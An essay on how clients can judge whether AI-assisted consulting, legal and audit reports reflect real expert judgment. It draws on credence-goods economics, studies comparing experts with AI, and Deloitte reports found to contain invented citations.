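# How clients can verify that AI-assisted professional work reflects expert judgment

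## What clients buy from professionals and why they struggle to check it

Consultants, lawyers and auditors sell expertise, and the deliverable, the finished work a client pays for, is usually a document such as a report, brief or opinion. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, professionals have been able to draft large parts of a deliverable with generative AI, software that produces text in response to written requests. A good professional still checks the facts and weighs the argument, and the client may get better work sooner, but a careless one passes the draft on unchecked. The two documents can look alike, and clients will struggle to tell them apart because they lack the expertise they are paying for.

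Most of the difficulty of checking professional work predates AI. Clients have always relied on indirect clues, and AI has made one of them, the quality of the writing, less reliable.

### Reports, briefs and opinions

A consulting report answers a business or policy question and usually ends in a recommendation. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, used a typical assignment in an experiment with the Boston Consulting Group. Consultants had to use a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands could grow most and how to improve it. The client pays for such a report, and the client's managers act on it. When the client is a government department, many of the people affected by the advice never saw the contract.

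A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a court. The client pays for it, the judge relies on it at least for an accurate account of the earlier decisions it cites, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for mistakes in it. A legal opinion is a lawyer's considered view of where the law stands on some question, such as whether a contract binds the parties. Clients often want an opinion for their own use, but in lending, the borrower commonly pays for it and the bank relies on it.

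An audit opinion is short, and its readers see almost none of the work behind it. Managers prepare the company's financial statements, and an outside accountant examines them and gives an opinion on whether, taken as a whole, they present the company fairly under the accounting rules. In US public companies, according to the *In-Depth Guide to Public Company Auditing*, the audit committee (a group of the company's directors) appoints the auditor and sets the fee. The company therefore pays its own auditor, and MyEducator's *What Is Auditing and Why Does It Matter?* cites a survey in which the average fee was $2.4 million for the 2022 fiscal year. But investors rely on the opinion, and the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, says in *AS 1000* (2024) that the auditor's obligation to protect them goes beyond any relationship with management or the audit committee.

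Whether people paid for professional work or only read it affects how they can check it. A company that bought a consulting report can call the consultant, ask for the spreadsheet and withhold the final payment. A judge doesn't pay the lawyer but can question them in open court. An investor who reads an audit opinion can't question the auditor or withhold payment.

### Credence goods

Economists call services like these credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson classified goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, illustrates his classification with petrol, whose characteristics everybody knows; clothes, which the buyer inspects in the shop; and wine, which the buyer has to drink. Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition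 and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repair services as their typical example.

Professional advice fits the definition well. If a company closes a plant on a consultant's recommendation and then has a poor year, it cannot easily tell whether the advice was bad, because it cannot see how the year would have gone with the plant open. A legal opinion may never be tested because no dispute arises, in which case the client sees the same outcome whether the opinion was careful or sloppy. Audit is probably the clearest case. Most companies' accounts contain no serious misstatement, so an auditor who did almost nothing would usually give the correct opinion.

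Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use a slightly different definition, in which the expert knows better than the customer what quality the customer needs. They describe three abuses that can follow. In undertreatment, the customer needs a complex service and gets a simple one. In overtreatment, the customer needs a simple service and gets a complex one. In overcharging, the customer needs and gets the simple service but pays for the complex one. A client who pays for expert analysis and receives unchecked generation (AI output that no competent person has tested for its facts and reasoning) is undertreated and, in the ordinary sense, overcharged.

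There is some evidence that experts treat uninformed customers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts have an incentive to be honest if a few conditions hold. The most important condition for clients is that they can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for an inadequate result. A driver who asks the mechanic to put the old part in the boot, for example, gets some evidence that it was replaced. But clients may also be unable to see how much effort the expert put into the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set this problem aside because it is not peculiar to credence goods. It is the central problem for AI-assisted work, where the client can read the diagnosis and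 wants to know whether a person actually made it.

### What used to stand in for checking

Since clients could not inspect the work, they looked at things they could see.

Reputation gave clients some comfort, because a firm with a name to lose has a reason to be careful. But that name rests on earlier work, possibly by other people, and on the satisfaction of earlier clients who could not judge quality either. Lawyers and auditors must qualify for a licence and can lose it, but in most countries anybody may sell management consulting. A licence is evidence that its holder passed the examinations, but not that they read every page of the work they deliver. A high fee used to suggest many hours of expert work, but it is weaker evidence of that once a machine can do the drafting.

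Clients could also judge professionals by their writing, because a person who did not understand a merger used to have a hard time producing forty clear and specific pages about one. Good prose was hard for everyone to write but harder for the incompetent. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, this difference makes a signal informative.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyzes what happens when AI narrows the gap in effort between weak and strong writers. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reputation for competence is worth 30 hours of work to any writer, and each step up in a document's quality takes a weak writer 10 hours and a strong writer 4. The strong writer can stand out by going up three steps, which takes 12 hours, because matching that would take the weak writer 30 hours, as much as the reputation is worth. If a free AI tool then cuts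 the time per step to 1.5 hours for the weak writer and 1 hour for the strong writer, the weak writer would be willing to go up nearly 20 steps. The strong writer must then go up 20 steps to stand out, which takes 20 hours, 8 more than without the tool.

In other cases that Vaccari analyses, strong and weak job applicants submit the same document, so the reader cannot use it to tell them apart. Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, then becomes more important. A firm that tries to show its competence through a polished report is in much the same position as these applicants.

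Evidence from real markets supports this, with some complications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on bids between $30 and $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and it no longer predicted completion among those hired. Reputation was a poor substitute because what employers could observe about a worker, including on-platform reputation, explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Small coding jobs are very different from audits, and a law firm's name surely carries more information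 than a freelancer's star rating.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in which job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT. Access to the tool raised evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by a modest 4–9%, and evaluators asked for more of the costlier evidence, such as background investigations. The effect reversed among writers from non-English-speaking countries, because the tool helped experts more than non-experts and so made the experts easier to identify. AI therefore benefits both a consultant whose clumsy English used to hide good analysis and that consultant's client.

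An experiment at the Boston Consulting Group is worrying for clients because consultants who used AI were wrong more often, yet their recommendations got higher marks. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants a task that involved choosing a brand. Of those who worked without AI, 84% picked the right one, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and had some training in how to prompt it. Graders who did not know the right answer, which is roughly a client's situation, then scored each recommendation out of ten for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The average score was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4, and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Even among consultants who picked the wrong brand, those with AI scored higher.

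The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would struggle without human guidance, and on 18 other tasks in the same study AI made the work faster and better. Models have improved a lot since, so the error rates are out of date. But readers' ratings went up while accuracy went down, and that gap probably persists. *The Appearance of Knowing*, a 2026 essay on organisation theory, argues more generally that AI has made the appearance of knowledge easy to produce, in the form of "plausible claims that circulate as if warranted".

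### Five ways AI output goes wrong

The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, has published a practical list of what can be wrong with such claims. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes five categories of faulty output from large language models (the systems behind tools like ChatGPT). The guidance is for audit firms, but the categories apply just as well to a brief or a consulting report. The examples below are invented.

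| Error | Meaning | Example | Could a lay client spot it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made the information up | A brief cites a judgment that no court ever gave | Often, by looking for the source |
| Omission | Something that belongs in the document is missing | A summary of board minutes leaves out a threatened lawsuit | Rarely |
| Distortion | The text misstates the meaning, emphasis or implications of real information | A study found savings in two small hospitals; the consultants' report promises them everywhere | Sometimes, by reading the source |
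| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | An auditor rates each financial control as sound and so calls the whole system sound, though every control depends on one employee | Seldom |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or departs without reason from earlier output | The summary gives a saving of 12% and chapter four gives 9% | Yes, by careful reading |

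The last column needs some qualification. Clients need no expertise to find out whether a published source exists, but they have no source to consult if the model invented a remark from a confidential interview. Distortion is harder to detect because the source exists and the reader has to understand it. Clients can spot an inconsistency only if they see both conflicting statements, so a final report that contradicts an earlier draft looks coherent to anyone who never saw the draft.

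When a report omits something, nothing in the text may make the reader suspicious. A client may still notice the omission if it knows the subject firsthand, as a board would if a report on its own company ignored the largest customer. Otherwise, someone has to check the source material. In the FRC's example of an audit firm using AI to summarise board minutes, the auditors must read the minutes themselves.

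Lay clients are worst at spotting faulty reasoning, and fluent prose makes it harder to spot. The FRC counts overconfident assertion as a form of faulty reasoning, and advises firms to warn staff about any tool whose output sounds confident even when it is wrong. Professionals made all five kinds of error long before language models existed, but their muddled arguments tended to come in muddled prose, which could alert a reader to the problem.

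### A report with 200 claims

A hospital group might pay a consulting firm to advise on whether to merge two emergency departments. The firm's report might contain 200 checkable factual claims about patient numbers, travel times, what staff said, what published studies found and what health regulations require. It might also contain 10 judgments, including the recommendation to merge, the rating of the risk to patients as moderate, and the choice to forecast demand from the past five years of data when ten were available.

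A patient reader without medical training can often check a claim by comparing it with a source. But at ten minutes each, checking all 200 would take more than 33 hours, and the client would be redoing a good part of the work it paid for. The claims also differ in importance. If the travel times are badly wrong, the recommendation may no longer hold, while a wrong date on a study probably wouldn't affect it.

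Clients can't check a judgment against a source. Two competent experts might disagree about a risk rating, so the useful questions are whether a qualified person weighed the alternatives and could defend the choice.

Hallucinations and distortions will mostly be among the 200 claims, where a client with enough time can find them. Faulty reasoning will mostly be in the 10 judgments and the steps that lead to them. An omission will be on neither list, so if nobody wrote down that the nearest ambulance station is about to close, the hospital group could confirm all 200 claims and still merge the departments on bad advice.

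## What counts as expert judgment in an AI-assisted document

A client who asks whether an expert did the work may want to know who wrote it, who thought about it or who will take responsibility for it. A lawyer working alone used to do all three, so the client had little reason to separate them. Once AI writes the draft, the client has to decide which of these to ask about.

A document reflects expert judgment on a question if a competent person considered the question, could have changed the result, and can defend it.

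Competence depends on the question, so a tax lawyer would not count as an expert on emergency departments. Considering a question also takes more than checking that the draft makes sense. In the hospital example, a consultant who reads that the merger carries a moderate risk to patients would have to ask what could make the risk high and look for it in the hospital group's data.

Expert judgment requires that the expert's view could have changed the result, even if it didn't. A lawyer who weighs an AI's advice against the alternatives and then agrees with it has used her judgment. She hasn't if she could not change the advice, perhaps because the firm had already given it to the client, or if she would have approved whatever the draft recommended. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lead reviewers to approve drafts this way without noticing.

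To defend a result, a person has to explain why it beats the closest alternative and what new fact would overturn it, without asking the AI again. People can do this for text they didn't write. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomized trial that four Minnesota professors ran with about 100 law students. One group used AI to summarize a legal rule from a set of sources, and the other worked without it. Both then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier wrote better memos. They also understood the rule no worse, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. But these students had the sources in front of them and up to 75 minutes to read and write, and a consultant with a deadline may not have the sources or that much time.

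A good defense of a report in a meeting is evidence that somebody has thought about the question, but not that they did so before the report was finished. A consultant could read the report for the first time on the way to the client's office and think up decent reasons then.

All of this applies to each question separately. An expert may have weighed the hospital merger carefully but never questioned the choice of data behind the forecast.

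### Authorship, correctness, hours and signatures

A document can reflect expert judgment even if the expert wrote little or none of it. Judges issue opinions that their clerks drafted, but the judges still decide the cases. Competent people make mistakes and an unread AI draft may happen to be right, so correctness alone doesn't show whether a document reflects expert judgment.

Hours are a poor measure of judgment, although many clients pay by the hour. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases. Some students had an AI tool that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the evidence from the case file. They spent 26% less time on each requirement than the students without the tool, and their accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher.

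In a sign-off, a named professional formally takes responsibility for a deliverable. A partner's signature looks the same whether a colleague spent a month thinking through the report or nobody thought about it.

### Five cases

The definition gives clear answers in some cases and awkward ones in others.

| Case | Did a competent person consider the question? | Could that person have changed the result? | Can that person defend it? | Expert judgment? |
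|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert writes nothing but rejects three AI drafts for stated reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A consultant pastes in human-written boilerplate from an old job | Not for this client | No | Probably not | No |
| An AI report is correct, and nobody read it | No | No | No | No |
| A partner signs after five minutes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Depends on who else worked on it |
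| An expert overrules an AI answer and makes it worse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but wrong |

A lawyer can exercise expert judgment over an AI-drafted document without writing any of it. Suppose she uses AI to draft advice on whether her client can end a supply contract. She rejects the first draft because it relies on a decision that a higher court reversed, the second because it ignores the notice period, and the third because it assumes that her client complained in writing. She accepts the fourth unchanged. Her reasons for rejecting the others show which legal and factual issues she considered. If she had rejected them for being too long or too stiff, she would have been editing rather than exercising legal judgment.

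Boilerplate can lack expert judgment even though a human wrote every word, perhaps with great care, because it was written for a different client. Standard text is often the best available, and a contract lawyer who rewrote every clause would serve clients badly. The client needs the lawyer to judge whether the old text fits the new situation. A lawyer who pastes the clause in from habit hasn't done that, whether or not AI was involved.

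A partner may have good grounds for signing a report after five minutes. If a senior manager worked on it for weeks, and the partner spent those five minutes on the two questions most likely to undermine its conclusions, the report reflects the manager's judgment and some of the partner's. If only the partner reviewed it, five minutes isn't enough time even to read it.

Very short reviews can become a formality even without AI. In the Los Angeles court that Worledge and colleagues studied, staff attorneys check requests for default judgment, a ruling that a creditor can win because the debtor never responded. The attorneys spend an average of about four minutes per case verifying more than a dozen legal requirements, and the files in the researchers' sample ran to about 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements that the researchers audited, though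 six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. When reviewers approve everything, it is hard to believe that their judgment could have changed the result.

When an expert replaces a good AI answer with a worse one, the definition still counts that as expert judgment, even though the client would have been better off without it. Sometimes people also disagree about whether the expert made the answer worse. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a GPT model on appeals against criminal convictions, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and which way earlier decisions pointed. The model followed the earlier decisions and was almost unaffected by sympathy, while human judges applied the law less consistently. Which decisions people prefer may depend on whether they want judges to apply the law strictly or think mercy is part of the job.

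### The argument that only the result matters

That last case, set beside the correct report nobody read, suggests that clients have no reason to care about expert judgment at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Clients hire professionals to get good results, such as sound advice, a contract that holds or accounts that investors can trust.
2. How the professional reached the result matters to the client only because it makes a good result more or less likely.
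3. Clients can judge the result itself, or can learn how often a given way of working gets it right.
4. So clients should look at results and track records, and ignore whether an expert weighed anything.

There are good reasons to judge professional work by its quality rather than by how it was produced. Clients don't usually ask whether an engineer did the long division by hand, and a patient choosing between surgeons should care more about their survival rates than about how long they deliberate. A client who valued expert judgment for its own sake would prefer an expert's wrong answer to an AI's right one, which seems backwards.

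The weakest premise is that clients can judge results. Professional advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers may be unable to judge its quality even after they receive it, and some of its results take decades to appear. A pension fund that takes advice on its obligations for the next 30 years may not know whether the advice was good until the advisers have retired.

Track records could fill the gap, since a client who knew that an AI system gets 95 out of 100 similar questions right could rely on it for the next one. In law, such records barely exist. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reviews the research on legal AI and concludes that a handful of studies, each testing particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time, is not enough for a lawyer to judge how far to trust a tool on her current matter. Law firms don't publish their partners' error rates either, and where researchers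 have tested lawyers, the scores are not especially reassuring.

Some duties also require a person to do the work, so a correct result is not enough. An audit opinion is false if no auditor examined the accounts, even if the accounts are perfect. Any document that begins "in our opinion" is likewise false if nobody at the firm formed that opinion.

Clients also pay for an accountable person who will explain the advice, take their call when the facts change and have something to lose if the advice was careless. An insurer could cover the cost of bad advice, but it couldn't explain why the hospital forecast used five years of data. An AI system could produce an explanation, although Worledge and colleagues point to research showing that a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its answer. People also make up reasons after the fact, but a professional who expects to have to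 defend the advice has a motive to think it through beforehand, which benefits the client even if they never ask for an explanation.

The results-only argument therefore holds for work whose quality the client can judge quickly and easily, such as a logo, but not for audit opinions. For most legal and consulting advice, whether it holds depends largely on how good the work would be without an expert's involvement.

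### How well AI does paid work alone

The best-known measure is based only on the finished work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, each with a brief, input files and the work a professional had produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost more than $10,000. The researchers gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps. Three human evaluators then compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether it was at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

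When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes. A later update from the Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported a best score of 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which was released in November 2026.

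AI working alone still falls short on more than half of these projects, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. One client wanted a bathroom redesign with realistic pictures. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have come from was crude and malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have known. The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators. GPT-5.5's success rate was 17.9% when scored by the AI judge and about 6% when scored by humans. The human evaluators needed only about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a client hiring for the work wouldn't normally have.

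The index has limited bearing on lawyers, auditors and consultants. Much of it covers design, video, audio and architecture, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, which is how professionals learn much of what they know about a case. For legal work, *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that models do well on individual tasks but cannot yet reliably complete demanding, multi-step matters. On one benchmark, no model met every criterion on any matter.

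### Experts, AI and the two together

AI now often outperforms professionals on short tasks. In a 2025 legal research test reported in Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*, AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers averaged 69%. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* describes a test from the same year in which human lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time and the best AI tool 73.3%, a difference of one draft across the 30 tasks.

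These tasks have fairly clear standards, but *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* is evidence that experts don't necessarily do better than AI even when the answer is a matter of judgment. Sixteen American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that contract-law students ask, then compared answers without knowing which came from a colleague and which from AI. They preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues'. Answering a student's question is much easier than advising a client, since nobody has to find out the facts first, but the professors were judging reasoning in an area where two opposing answers can both be good.

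A client usually gets an expert working with AI, so the more relevant comparison is between that combination and the AI alone. The Los Angeles trial is one of the few studies that test both. Averaged over the seven legal requirements, law students working alone were right about 88% of the time, the AI alone about 93%, and students with the AI about 94%. The students therefore improved on the AI by roughly one point, which was not a statistically significant difference. On one requirement, whether the creditor asked for more than the original complaint did, students with the AI scored 91% and the AI alone 93%. The students were new to this work, and experienced court staff might add more.

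In consulting, results depend on how people use AI. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) analyzed how 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a brand-choosing task like the one in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. About 27% handed over the whole job and accepted the output with few or no changes. About 60% worked with the AI throughout, questioning its answers and asking it to check them. The other 14% kept control of the analysis and used AI only for chosen parts, and this group picked the right brand most often.

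The 60% are a reason to be cautious about treating a log of prompts as evidence of expert judgment. Those consultants were clearly engaged, but some objected to the AI's wrong answer and then dropped the objection when it replied confidently. The researchers also warn that a firm's data on how often staff edit AI output may look the same for a consultant who accepts the AI's first answer and one who argues with it for an hour before accepting a better one.

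AI can spoil good work in law too. In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

Evidence from accounting is mostly about speed. In *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie studied 79 small and mid-sized firms and found that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week. Their reports were also 12% more detailed, according to WICPA's *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds* (2026). More detail is a good sign, but it doesn't show that the accountants' own judgment made the books more accurate.

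### What the expert adds

An expert who reviews AI output fixes some of its errors and spoils some of its correct answers, so the value of the review depends on how good the AI already is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers she sees and wrongly overrules 4% of the right ones. If the AI gets 200 answers out of 1,000 wrong, she fixes 100 and spoils 32, so the document ends up with 68 fewer errors. If a newer model gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer, working just as carefully, fixes 25 and spoils 38, so her review adds 13 errors.

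She could avoid this by overruling the AI less often, but only if she knows how reliable it is on this kind of question, and there is little evidence on that. She would probably do better to focus on areas where she knows something the AI doesn't. The consultant on the hospital merger may have walked through both emergency departments and heard from a nurse that the ambulance station is due to close. If nobody gave the AI that fact, it couldn't work it out through better reasoning.

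If expert review raised the accuracy of the hospital report's 200 factual claims by only one percentage point, as in the Los Angeles trial, it would correct about two of them. Whether that is worth a week of a consultant's time depends on how serious those two errors are.

Clients don't need to pay for expert judgment on everything. A company that wants a quick market summary may sensibly buy an AI report that nobody has read, as long as it knows nobody has read it and the price reflects that.

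## Consulting reports delivered with unchecked AI errors

In 2025 and 2026, governments in Australia, Canada and New Zealand learned of serious mistakes in four reports they had bought from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte has acknowledged using AI on three of them but hasn't said whether it used AI on the fourth, which concerned staffing at Wellington's city council. *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions similar problems with AI-written reports at KPMG and PwC.

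### Invented books in a welfare review

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine the IT system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and the department's policies. Its 237-page report cost about A$440,000 and came out in July 2025.

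Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read Deloitte's report a few weeks later and didn't recognize the titles of books it cited. *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government* (Graell, 2025) describes him knocking on colleagues' doors to ask about works attributed to them. One was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law, on a subject outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press that the book "sounded preposterous" (Newsday, 2025). He took his findings to the *Australian Financial Review*.

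On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of errors in Deloitte's report. The department later released the list with its letters to Deloitte. Crawford had confirmed that two books attributed to her did not exist, although Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, also seemed not to exist. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. It also misdescribed a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato, a welfare recipient, brought against the government, and attributed a made-up quotation to a Federal Court judge. According to GPTZero, a company that sells citation checks, the department eventually counted more than 50 suspect citations.

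Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September. It had proposed using a ChatGPT-based tool to analyze the system's code, and the employment department had agreed after an internal assessment. Just before delivery, the Deloitte team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for what it called publishing tasks. The team asked the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case. It also entered the source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete the citations in the right style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

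Deloitte also told the finance officials that its client knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the employment department's deputy secretary, disputed this in a letter to the firm on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologized for poorly transcribed citations but had never told the department that AI was the cause. By then Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and Rishniw asked for the final instalment back. Deloitte repaid the instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, said the firm should have returned the whole fee.

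The department published a corrected version on its website on 3 October. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) says the reference list was rewritten and more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted. The new version disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used AI. But Deloitte's letter listing the changes mentioned only the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved, and not the tools that caused the errors. In an apology letter on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. This appears inconsistent with its September account, which said staff had reviewed AI output in line with the firm's policies.

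### Newfoundland and Labrador's health plan

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors, and released it in May 2025. Six months later the *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that some of the research papers Deloitte had cited did not exist. Some of these papers carried the names of real researchers who said they had never worked together (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was listed as a co-author with six people, only three of whom she had worked with.

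Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the report, but had used it "selectively" to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct those citations and stood by its recommendations. Tomblin Murphy suspected much heavier use. An invented co-author list is consistent with either account, so it doesn't show how much of the other 500 pages AI generated. In late November the report was still on the government's website, the government had not publicly addressed the errors, and nobody had announced a refund.

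### Wellington's 330 surplus posts

Wellington City Council paid NZ$435,000 for a staffing review, in which Deloitte concluded in November 2025 that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. It later emerged that Deloitte had double-counted current employees and vacant roles, and had relied on three-year-old data from the Taxpayers' Union, a group that campaigns for lower government spending.

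IT Brief's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) describes a council paper that lists further errors. Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million. It had also assumed that any role with "project" in the title was a duplicate. The council paper put the number of surplus staff closer to 284, without correcting for other assumptions that might be wrong.

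In September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report. He did not say which parts or what share of the text. Deloitte has neither confirmed nor denied his claim. It replied that it uses AI tools "where appropriate", that a human has to sign off on any analysis, findings and conclusions, and that it was satisfied the conclusions reflected its professional judgment.

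### The Perth university merger

Western Australia's government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging Perth's University of Western Australia, Curtin University and Murdoch University. Its result became the headline of a Times Higher Education article, *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026). This time Deloitte disclosed in the report itself that it had used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread.

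Critics, first in a Reddit post, soon pointed out that the report cited sources that don't exist. Deloitte called these minor errors, and the government told the firm to correct and reissue the report. *Guardian Australia* then found an addition error in the appendix. Deloitte had given the total of two costs of merging Curtin with the University of Western Australia as A$399 million, but they add up to A$659 million. Stanciuc reports that by 25 October the state had written to Deloitte to speed up a refund.

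Some of the loudest critics had a stake in the outcome. In Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026), the vice-chancellor of Murdoch University, which faces a merger it may not want, ridicules the projected benefits. His stake is a reason to check his arguments, but it doesn't affect whether a source exists or whether two costs add up.

### Who found the errors

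| Report | Price | Main errors | Who found them | AI use disclosed beforehand | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, welfare penalties | A$440,000 | Invented books and court quotation | An academic, then a newspaper | To the client, for code analysis only | A$97,587 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador, health staffing | C$1.6 million | Invented research papers | A local news outlet | None reported | None known in November 2025 |
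| Wellington, council staffing | NZ$435,000 | Double-counting, old data, wrong salaries | Unclear at first; the council later found more | None reported | None reported |
| Western Australia, university merger | A$166,000 | Invented references, wrong totals | Reddit users, then a newspaper | In the report | State seeking one in October 2026 |

There is no sign in any of these cases that the client checked the references or the arithmetic before publishing. The Australian employment department had looked carefully at one use of AI, the code analysis, but later learned about the invented books from a journalist. The finance department learned from the media too, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens' account of a Senate hearing.

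Western Australia's government probably had plenty of time to check Deloitte's analysis of the university merger. Times Higher Education's *University merger ‘on the cards’ in Western Australia* (2026) reported in April that the state's education minister already had an unpublished cost-benefit study of the merger. If that study included Deloitte's analysis, the government had it for about six months before strangers on the internet found the fake references.

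These were among the easiest errors for a lay client to catch. Rudge was suspicious because he knew his colleagues' work, but a civil servant who had never heard of Crawford could have searched a library catalog for her book. At three minutes each, checking a hundred references would take five hours, which is little for a report with a fee of A$440,000. Adding up two costs in an appendix takes seconds. Perhaps officials assumed that a firm charging that much had already made these checks, and before AI they would usually have been right that the books existed.

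All four clients were public bodies that released the reports, and people were already arguing about the subjects. Rudge came across the welfare review because the press was discussing it, and university staff in Perth had a strong reason to read a report that might lead to job losses. A market study that a company buys and files away has no such readers. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often consultants deliver invented sources, and errors in private reports may well be going unnoticed.

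### Can the findings survive?

Deloitte has defended its findings each time. In the corrected Australian report, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI*, the firm wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations". Deloitte Canada said that its citation corrections did not affect the findings. Western Australia's government said it had been told the same about the merger study's modeling and findings. In Wellington, where the problem was the data, Deloitte stood by its conclusions.

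In the Australian case, the findings could hold even if some citations are wrong. The version of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework* that Deloitte wrote as a statement of assurance lists methods that include a technical evaluation of the IT system, staff interviews, comparisons with similar programs elsewhere and a review of academic literature. If Deloitte read the code and found that it applied a penalty in the wrong circumstances, that finding doesn't depend on the cited book by Crawford.

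Findings about what the law requires are more vulnerable to invented sources. Rudge thought the invented court quotation was worse than the invented books, because the report was effectively auditing whether the department was obeying the law. Deloitte's conclusions might still be right, but the report supported them partly with that quotation.

A conclusion that relied on an invented source is still justified only if the remaining evidence is enough or a real source supports the same claim.

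If the remaining evidence was enough, the citations were unnecessary, and the client had been misled about how well the literature supported the advice. Rudge called them "tokens of legitimacy". A firm that relies on this defense concedes that it cited works nobody had read to support conclusions it had reached some other way. That might be forgivable in an academic introduction, but an assurance report exists so that its reader can rely on the evidence.

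If the firm instead replaces the invented source with a real one, somebody has to read it to check that it supports the claim. Correcting the title of Carney's article would make the footnote accurate, but according to the journalist's query, Deloitte had cited the article to justify design principles for the software, while Carney was arguing against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. The article could still contain a useful passage about software design.

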